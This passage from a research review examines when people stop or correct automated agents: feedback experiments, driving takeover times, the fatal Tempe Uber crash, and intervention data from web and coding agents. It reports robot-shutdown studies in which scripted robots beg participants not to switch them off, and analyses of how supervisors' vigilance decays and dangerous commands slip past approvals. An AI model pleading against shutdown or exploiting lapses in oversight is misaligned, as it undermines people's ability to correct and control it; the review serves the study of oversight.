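The researchers scripted all three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as its label suggested. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same for everyone and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
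|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If the walk through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, the detour has an advantage of 4 for a bad dog that usually walks through the squares, 0 for an alright dog that usually takes the detour, and −4 for a good dog that usually takes the shortest route.

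The data only partly fit that account. An alright dog that takes its usual detour should get a neutral response, but it got the harshest average response of the three, although the difference between it and the good dog was not significant. Participants may have punished it for failing to improve, comparing its behavior with what they wanted rather than with what it usually did. They could also have taken the labels as a cue for how to respond, since the researchers described the dog as bad or good before anyone had trained it.

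Participants in this experiment could not stop the dog. If stops work the same way, a supervisor will let a beginner take a detour but halt an agent that she thinks has mastered the route when it takes the same one. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that supervisors corrected a competent arm earlier than an incompetent one, and more often unnecessarily. It seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that a run of successes made people intervene less. A difference in how the tasks defined success might explain this. Chen and colleagues fixed the value of every outcome in advance, so a good record could only make failure seem less likely. Wang and colleagues let people decide what performance was acceptable, so a good record could also raise their standard. No experiment has yet separated the two effects.

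Few later studies have tested MacGlashan and colleagues' 2017 finding that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) hypothesised that people who rate a learning agent in real time praise any attempt at first and expect results later. It used an image-recognition network to group similar stretches of play in three computer games, then checked whether they received similar ratings. Ratings of similar play often differed, most clearly in the two games that required longer exploration and less so in bowling. A shifting standard would explain this, but tired or careless raters would produce much the same pattern. A review from August 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still relies on the 2017 experiment as evidence that feedback depends on the policy. It leaves open whether the same holds for other signals that people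 give relative to current behaviour.

### Robots that ask to stay on

A person may also hesitate to stop the agent because it feels unkind. In the ideal rule, this reluctance adds to C.

In the standard experiment on the subject, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a puzzle game with a cat-like robot and then switch it off with a dial. The instructions warned that this would erase the robot's memory and personality forever, and the robot begged them not to do it. All 38 participants in the analysis switched it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Only eight people played with the clever, agreeable version, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues think the hesitation shows that people saw the robot as partly alive, but they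 acknowledge that a clever robot may also have looked more expensive.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) added a comparison group whose robot did not object. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot cried, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

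Sympathy does not explain all 13 cases. Some people said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of pressing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a free choice. Unexpectedly, people hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike until then suddenly objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed, so surprise alone can delay a stop.

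In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) tested whether people would obey a robot when this meant disobeying a human, which is a harder test of obedience than a free choice. Before the task began, they told 106 students in Hungary that they must switch the robot off at the end. When the students went to do this, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off at that point. The share was similar whether the student had worked as the robot's equal (13 of 38), supervised it (10 of 35) or only talked to it (12 of 33).

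The figure is close to the 30% in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment. Őrsi and colleagues also counted people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, and everyone switched the robot off in the end, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of people refused. The study had no group whose robot stayed silent, so it can't show how many would have hesitated anyway. Supervisors who went ahead did so faster than people in the other roles, and those who held back took longer to decide. Being in charge may make a plea easier to dismiss, though the experimenter timed these decisions by hand.

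In all three experiments the robot was harmless, so even slight reluctance to switch it off could be enough to leave it on. The ideal rule suggests that reluctance would matter less when an accident would be more serious. If reluctance counts as one extra minute on top of the two that a stop already takes, the threshold for stopping rises from 17% to 25% for the glass jar and from 50% to 75% for the plastic one. For an accident that would waste 200 minutes, it rises only from 1% to 1.5%. None of these studies combined a plea with a real danger, so we don't know whether people make this adjustment.

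Even a robot that doesn't speak can provoke such feelings. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws in front of an industrial arm that moved as if it were following their work. The researcher told them that the arm was collecting data for its training. The students then switched it off. For some, all the motors cut out at once, as in an ordinary shutdown, and most of this group described the arm as having died. For the rest, the arm first folded slowly inwards, and most of them said it had gone to sleep. The students gave these descriptions after the shutdown, so the study measured how a stop feels, not whether people delay it. An operator who has watched an arm "die" several times might wait a little longer next time, but nobody has tested this.

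### Showing the supervisor where the agent fails

If people misjudge when to step in because they don't know what the agent will do, showing them in advance might help. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *You just can't go around killing people*, set out the problem for an agent whose policy is fixed. At any step, the human can take over for h steps, at a penalty of c points, after which the agent resumes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on h as well as c. If human control is better by 0.5 points per step and c is 2, a takeover is worthwhile only if it lasts more than four steps.

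To decide well, the human has to know where the agent performs badly and whether those failures matter. Menkes and colleagues give the example of an automated car that keeps changing lanes for no reason on an empty road. The driver gains little from learning about this habit, because it affects neither safety nor travel time.

The method selects a handful of recorded episodes to show the human before she starts. A computer program learns to imitate the agent from a candidate set, and the set is scored by how well the program then predicts what the agent does in situations new to the program. A search algorithm looks for the set with the best score. The hope is that a set that teaches a program well will also teach a person.

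One experiment showed 160 people a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only slow down. Each person watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring selection. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. In five of the pairs, one car was about to make a mistake. People who had watched the high-scoring selection picked the right scene more often (p = 0.02).

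The forced choice limits what we can conclude about stopping from this result. In each pair, participants had to take over one of the two cars, so they could not raise a false alarm by stopping both or miss a failure by stopping neither. They also had unlimited time and faced no penalty for taking over. The study shows that good examples help people recognise where an agent needs help, which is p in the ideal rule, but not that they would then set a sensible threshold. It also compared better examples with worse ones, without a group that saw no examples.

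In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed people a selection of an agent's episodes and asked them to pick out the same agent from among others. If the selection contained collisions, people tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how often it changed lanes. A few memorable crashes may draw attention away from everything else in the examples, so a supervisor who has watched them could stop the agent in lanes where it drives well.

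For a learning agent, the examples also go out of date, because each round of training can move the fault to a different lane or remove it. The supervisor then needs a new selection of examples or a way to notice the change herself. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from people much more than how people can tell whether their feedback improved the agent.

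## How often do supervisors stop too late or not at all?

A supervisor who knows exactly where an agent fails can still act too late, because stopping it takes time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's takeover into perceiving a signal, making sense of it, choosing a response, returning hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. More generally, a supervisor has to look at the agent, notice that something is wrong, decide whether to step in, and act. The machine then takes time to stop.

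Most measurements of these delays come from automated cars. A car's policy doesn't normally change during a drive, but the driver has much the same job as someone training a robot. Both watch a machine that mostly works without help and have to step in when it doesn't.

### How delays use up lead time

In a hypothetical example, an automated car drives at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle and does nothing to avoid it. The obstacle becomes visible 100 metres ahead, while the driver is looking at the dashboard. The car can brake at 9 m/s².

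| Stage | Time taken (s) | Distance covered (m) | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking:** she raises her eyes to the road | 1.0 | 20 | 80 |
| **Noticing:** she sees the obstacle | 0.5 | 10 | 70 |
| **Judging:** she decides that the car won't brake by itself | 1.0 | 20 | 50 |
| **Acting:** she moves her foot to the brake and presses it | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| **Coming to rest:** the car brakes to a halt | 2.2 | 22 | 18 |

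The obstacle is 5 seconds away when it comes into view. The driver brakes 3 seconds later, which leaves a lead time of 2 seconds. Braking takes 2.2 seconds, but the car still stops in time because it covers only half the distance it would at full speed. The shortest lead time that prevents this collision is therefore half the braking time, or 1.1 seconds.

If she looks at the dashboard one second longer, her lead time falls to 1 second and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. If she looks two seconds longer, it hits at full speed.

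### Takeovers that follow an alarm

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

Drivers took over after an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Takeover time therefore partly measures how soon people think they need to act. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds in experiments that tested this directly. People were also one second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments with repeated failures may underestimate how long a supervisor would take after months without one.

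Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without an alarm. An alarm alerts the driver that something is wrong, and often that she must act, so it shortens or removes the noticing and judging stages. In experiments that compared conditions with and without an alarm, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster on average with one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates alarms with a much larger reduction, 64.7%.

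Yet across all the studies Zhang and colleagues pooled, the average time was shorter without an alarm (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75). This is probably because studies without alarms more often involved cars whose drivers had to watch the road, while studies with alarms tended to let drivers read or watch films. The comparison within experiments is therefore a better guide to an alarm's effect.

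Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that simulators may misrepresent how quickly drivers take over. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulated takeovers. They also stress that some drivers need far more time than the average. A car that allows only the average time will leave many people too little. But if the alarm comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

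These averages exclude the worst misses, because a driver who never takes over has no takeover time. They therefore don't measure how often people fail to respond.

### Takeovers that nobody prompts

Supervisors of learning agents usually have to notice trouble for themselves. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) points out that most research on drivers concerns takeovers requested by the car, and that takeovers started by the driver have received little attention. These are also harder to time, because there is no alarm to measure from and researchers have to decide when the danger became visible.

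Wang and Zhou avoided this problem in their recordings of everyday driving by measuring from the moment the system switched off. When the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at that moment, the last stage of the takeover, resolving the conflict, took a median of 2.1 seconds. They counted the conflict as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped gaining, for at least a second. About a quarter of these conflicts took more than five seconds to resolve.

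Some drivers may have had to act because they saw a vehicle ahead that the car had not detected. In 97 of the 323 cases where the car closed rapidly on the vehicle ahead, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video but was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. However, the recordings don't show what the manufacturer's software was tracking.

This collection includes only clips in which automated driving ended. A driver who sat through a near miss without touching the controls would not appear in it, so we can't tell from the 16,446 takeovers what share of dangerous situations drivers missed.

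### The Tempe collision

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in unusual detail one supervisor's failure to stop a car in time. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a single operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take control in an emergency.

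| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds before | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds before | The car leaves a curve, with the pedestrian about 74 metres ahead |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
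| About 1 second before | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had programmed the one-second pause before emergency braking to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. The operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began.

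The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and could brake at about 9 m/s², as in the example above. When the operator looked up, she had slightly less than the 1.1 seconds of lead time she needed, so even instant full braking would not quite have stopped the car in time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It calculated 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, apparently by subtracting the whole braking time from the time to impact. But a car covers less ground while braking than at constant speed, so the true figure is closer to 2.6 seconds. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent takeovers, mostly in simulators, so an attentive operator would have had little time to spare. She would still probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

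This operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the console, and streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She could respond to a prompt. When the system sounded an alarm about 19 minutes before the collision because it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later. But the prompt before the collision came far too late.

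The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. It also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent this. Five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, this system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

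When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Both changes address failures to watch the road. But one collision can't show that a low failure rate caused the distraction, since an operator might watch a show simply because nobody checks.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Watching for rare events becomes harder with time. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British radar operators to watch a clock hand for two hours and report irregularities in its movement. According to Scientific American, their accuracy dropped sharply after 30 minutes, and more recent versions of the experiment showed a similar decline after 15.

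A supervisor can also learn from experience not to watch. Suppose a machine needs help at random, on average once every 1,000 hours, and its supervisor looks away a third of the time. On average, 3,000 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, will pass before the machine needs help while she is looking away. Until then, looking away will seem harmless to her.

Some drivers in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, so an alert for wandering eyes, of the kind Uber installed, would not have helped them. All of the drivers who crashed trusted the automation highly, and requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded.

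Everyone in those experiments supervised highly reliable automation, so we can't tell from the results how many people would have crashed if it had failed more often. The experiment with a competent and an incompetent robot arm did vary the failure rate, and people missed a larger share of the mistakes when the arm failed more often. But even the competent arm would have failed in every fourth trial, so its supervisors never had to wait long for a failure, and we can learn little from the study about machines that work for hours or weeks between failures.

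Accidents don't necessarily increase when supervisors miss a larger share of failures, because the machine may also fail less often. Suppose one machine fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 5% of the failures, while a better machine fails once in the same time and its supervisor misses 28%. On average, the first supervisor misses 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours and the second misses 0.28. The better machine has 90% fewer failures, but only 44% fewer missed failures.

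### Drivers who stay attentive

Some studies of ordinary driving found few signs of complacency. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined what drivers did in 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Reviewers looked for "tricky situations" that called for the driver's attention. According to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of 8,682 such situations and reacted quickly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed hazard.

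The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the test-track result. The MIT team sampled only disengagements, which would leave out cases where a driver overlooked a hazard while Autopilot stayed on. Finding no misses in that sample is therefore weak evidence that misses were rare.

The drivers also met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, which they used for 34.8% of the 323,384 miles they drove. They therefore had good reason to keep watching and plenty of chances to learn where the system struggled. Victor and colleagues' drivers, by contrast, spent half an hour with almost no reason to doubt the automation.

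Drivers on ordinary journeys can also choose when to use the system. The MIT team's definition of functional vigilance, which The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* reproduces, includes the ability to decide when and where to hand over to the automation. By this definition, a driver who switches Autopilot off before every difficult junction is supervising it well, even if she would react slowly to a failure on an empty motorway.

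A study by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was similarly reassuring. *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* followed drivers of cars that control both steering and speed, and found that their behaviour was consistent with active supervision. It recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between their rate and the use of automation. The study could detect misses because it did not depend on the driver taking over. However, a moderate increase in risk could easily have gone undetected with only 71 events.

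Studies of where drivers look are less reassuring. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* observed 16 Tesla owners on motorways. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the drivers looked down and at the centre console more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The change came too soon to be caused by fatigue from long monitoring, which suggests that people relax as soon as the machine takes over.

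*Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 drivers who were new to driver-assistance systems as they used a Tesla for a month. Over time, they learned to satisfy the car's reminders to pay attention. They responded faster, and the system locked them out less often for ignoring the reminders. But they also triggered more first reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

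### Do AI agents weaken their supervisors' skills?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the concern from attention to ability. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction, wear down the abilities people need to supervise them ("Oversight degrades the overseer"). Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

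Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can check them, and its user also has her own task to finish, so she starts to approve steps without much thought. She also loses practice at the work the agent does for her, and gradually becomes worse at recognising its mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of good work, training could favour agents whose output is easy to approve without careful checking.

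Part of this argument has direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions let mistakes through. Most of Anthropic's paid testers also let a planted dangerous command through. But these findings describe how people supervise agents at one point in time, so they don't show that the same people used to do it better.

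The evidence for declining ability is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing with a model is a different task from watching an agent for errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that measured how well people caught an agent's mistakes before and after months of supervising it.

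The driving cases don't supply the missing evidence on skill loss. The NTSB ruled out the Tempe operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the collision, and the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had used the automation for only half an hour, far too short a time to forget how to brake. These people failed because of where they looked or what they expected. Rest or better information might correct such failures, but regaining a lost skill takes practice.

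Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. People may also adapt to the safeguard instead of the danger, like the Tesla drivers who learned to answer reminders quickly while watching the road less.

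Proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Planted errors might also help supervisors stay vigilant, by exposing them to failures more often. They suit software better than cars or heavy robots, where a staged failure could hurt someone. Because the organisation knows that each planted error is real, it can also count how many its supervisors miss, which it can't do from records of takeovers alone.

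## When do users of language-model agents step in?

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text chooses actions such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a button on a web page. Its user can stop it or take over, as a robot's supervisor can, but the decision to step in differs in several ways.

A language-model agent acts in separate steps. Someone supervising a robot can see it getting closer to a hazard, but a coding agent may read ten files harmlessly and then delete a database with its eleventh action. Its user often has to judge the danger from a line of text.

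A user can undo many of a language-model agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use agents that run on Claude, the company's language model. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Claude classified the actions, so the figure is an estimate. If a user can restore an edited file, stopping the agent late does little harm, and she can reasonably let it finish before she looks at the result.

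Users often leave agents to work unwatched, sometimes for a whole night. The self-driving company Nuro has agents do research overnight and return finished code for review in the morning, according to Anthropic.

Finally, most of these agents are not learning agents in the strict sense, because their training is over by the time someone supervises them. A user's correction becomes part of the text the model works from, and it usually affects only the current session. The user therefore has no reason to let an agent struggle so that it improves, and her mental model of it can stay accurate until the developer releases a new version.

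### Twenty people and 400 web tasks

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people aged 20 to 30 as they worked with an agent that browses the web. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and highlighted each action before performing it. Participants could let it continue, pause it, or take over the browser and later hand control back.

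The researchers asked people to collaborate with the agent on the tasks, which may have encouraged them to step in. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and submit one attempt, so the data probably leave out some of the worst runs.

The paper's totals for how much people did themselves (2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps) don't agree with its averages for each kind of task.

| | Average per set task | Average per chosen task | Total implied by the averages | Total stated |
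|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent steps** | 7.1 | 6.1 | 2,640 | 2,748 |
| **Human steps** | 1.6 | 0.9 | 500 | 1,476 |

The agent's totals roughly match the paper's averages, but the stated number of human steps is about three times what the averages imply. People performed 35% of all steps according to the stated totals and 16% according to the averages. The paper gives the ratio of human to agent steps as about 22% for set tasks and 16% for chosen ones. These ratios fit the averages, so people are more likely to have performed 16% of all steps than 35%.

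The agent took about 13 seconds per step on the set tasks. Drivers take over from an automated car in one to three seconds on average, so a participant who was watching usually had plenty of time to react.

Some participants said afterwards that they had stepped in because the agent clicked on the wrong thing or acted too early, for instance by choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Others said it had repeated an action that achieved nothing. People also intervened more on complicated pages, where they took over to operate drop-down menus or solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

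Some participants stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong because they wanted to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. They did this particularly when repeating a task that had gone wrong before. Of the reasons participants gave, this is the closest to the formula of Poletti and colleagues, in which a supervisor stops an agent because of harm she expects. These users could foresee the harm partly because they had already watched the agent fail.

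People also intervened when the agent went against their preferences. Sometimes it ignored a stated requirement, such as a price limit of $100 for shoes. In other cases the user had never stated the preference. Participants said they often left out details, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent doing something else. An observer who replayed the session couldn't tell whether such an intervention was a correct stop or a false alarm without asking the user what she wanted.

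Guo and colleagues describe these reasons but don't count them, so their study doesn't show whether people step in more often over errors or over preferences.

### Four styles of supervision

The researchers also looked for differences between the 20 participants. They measured how often each person intervened, how many steps the person took relative to the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and how often the agent got control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups.

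| Style | How often they stepped in | When they stepped in | What they did with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hands-off** | Rarely or never | | |
| **Takeover** | Seldom | Late | Usually kept it and finished the task |
| **Hands-on** | Often | Fairly late | Alternated with the agent |
| **Collaborative** | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently handed it back |

These are useful descriptions, but there is little evidence that people fall into four natural types. The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups among 20 people, an average of five per group. Two of the measures, how late people step in and whether they hand control back, also overlap. An intervention counts as handed back only if the agent acts again before the task ends, so someone who steps in to click the final button has no chance to hand control back. A stronger test would check whether the same people fall into the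 same groups on another day with a different agent.

### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. The test covered 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them. The table shows how some of the predictors did, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall. Gemma is a Google model that anyone can download and train further, and Gemini is one of Google's commercial models.

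| Predictor | Steps flagged | Interventions caught, of 37 | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict one | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemma before training | about 220 | 34 | 23.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason | 95 | 21 | 64.1% | 0.32 |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The gains are large because the untrained models did so badly. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts one. Half of its predicted interventions were correct, which is well above chance, but it missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. Gemini had a slightly higher F1 score without any training on these data.

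Guo and colleagues also devised a timing score that penalises early predictions more heavily the further they precede the real intervention. The trained Gemma and the best commercial model scored almost the same, at 0.303 and 0.293. The printed formula would give 0.68 to a predictor that never flags anything, but the paper reports 0, so the published definition must be incomplete.

Relative to flagging every step, these results are no better than those for robots. The best F1 score on the web was 0.32, compared with 0.26 for that baseline. Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress rule for a robot arm scored 0.27, compared with 0.15. Part of the difficulty may be that a model has access to the page and the history of actions, but not to preferences the user hasn't stated.

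Even a weak predictor might make an agent more pleasant to use. The researchers built a version that asked for help only when their model predicted an intervention, and 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier agent. Four of the 16 had used both agents. Because the new version asked for confirmation less often, people may have liked it for interrupting less rather than for asking at better times. Comparing it with an agent that asked equally rarely, but at random times, would help distinguish these explanations.

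### Short waits and late corrections

Coding agents provide far more data, and it comes from people doing their own work. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the point where the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in late 2025 and early 2026, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

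*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected independent records of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers chose to publish their logs and so may not be typical. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half.

Users have little reason to interrupt turns this short. If a user notices a mistake ten seconds into a 20-second turn, stopping the agent saves only ten seconds. If she can undo the mistake, she may as well let the turn finish and then ask for a correction. The logs fit this reasoning. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model identified the pushback, after the researchers had checked its labels against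 human labels.

A study that counted only interruptions would miss most of this supervision. But correcting an agent afterwards works only if the damage is visible and reversible, and some damage is neither. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security checker on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes to the project). In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, the checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Yet users interrupted the agent at similar rates in both kinds of session, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. They may not have noticed the flaws, or may have cared more about whether the program worked.

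An agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than the agent asked questions, which it did in only about 3% of turns. They studied a different group of users over a different period, so differences in the agent, its users or how questions were counted could explain the disagreement.

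A sensible stop can also look like a failure in the logs. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session and then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. One of the most common reasons for a low rating was that the user had interrupted the agent and ended the session before it delivered anything useful. Some of these users may have prevented a mistake, but the rating doesn't distinguish them from users who gave up too soon.

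### Do experienced users watch instead of approving?

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

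Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its account, new users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but several other explanations fit the same data.

The change in approvals can't easily explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Suppose that experience affects only how often people choose automatic approval, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and only 1% when it isn't. A difference that large seems unlikely, which suggests that something else changes too.

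Experienced users may interrupt more turns simply because their turns contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's request sets off about five actions on average and an expert's about 12. If users have a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 11% of 12-action turns, even if they watch no more closely. The analysis defines an expert as someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used Claude Code many times, so the example shows only that the explanation could work.

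The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the data end in early 2026. Someone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged roughly five a day. Following the same people from their first session would show whether they changed.

Users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of the 500,000 interruptions in Anthropic's breakdown, as reproduced by jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed their requirements in 5%. These common reasons don't suggest that people are mainly guarding against danger, although a correction could sometimes prevent damage.

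There is better evidence that people tire of approving each action. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Among real users, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about running commands. But the experiment tested only approvals. To find out whether watching works better, researchers would have to plant the same commands in sessions without approval requests and count how many users interrupted in time.

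Users do scrutinise what an agent sets out to do. In Anthropic's analysis of expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Consistent with this, they reject plans far more often than requests for permission. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

As agents improve, people may step in less, regardless of their own experience. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise among outside users, which was measured per turn, because interventions per turn can rise while interventions per session fall.

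Most individual users and small teams no longer start by approving each step, because since 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on their plans have used an automatic check by default. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. It returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Future records of approvals will therefore cover fewer and less typical actions, making them hard to compare with earlier records.

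### Failures that became public

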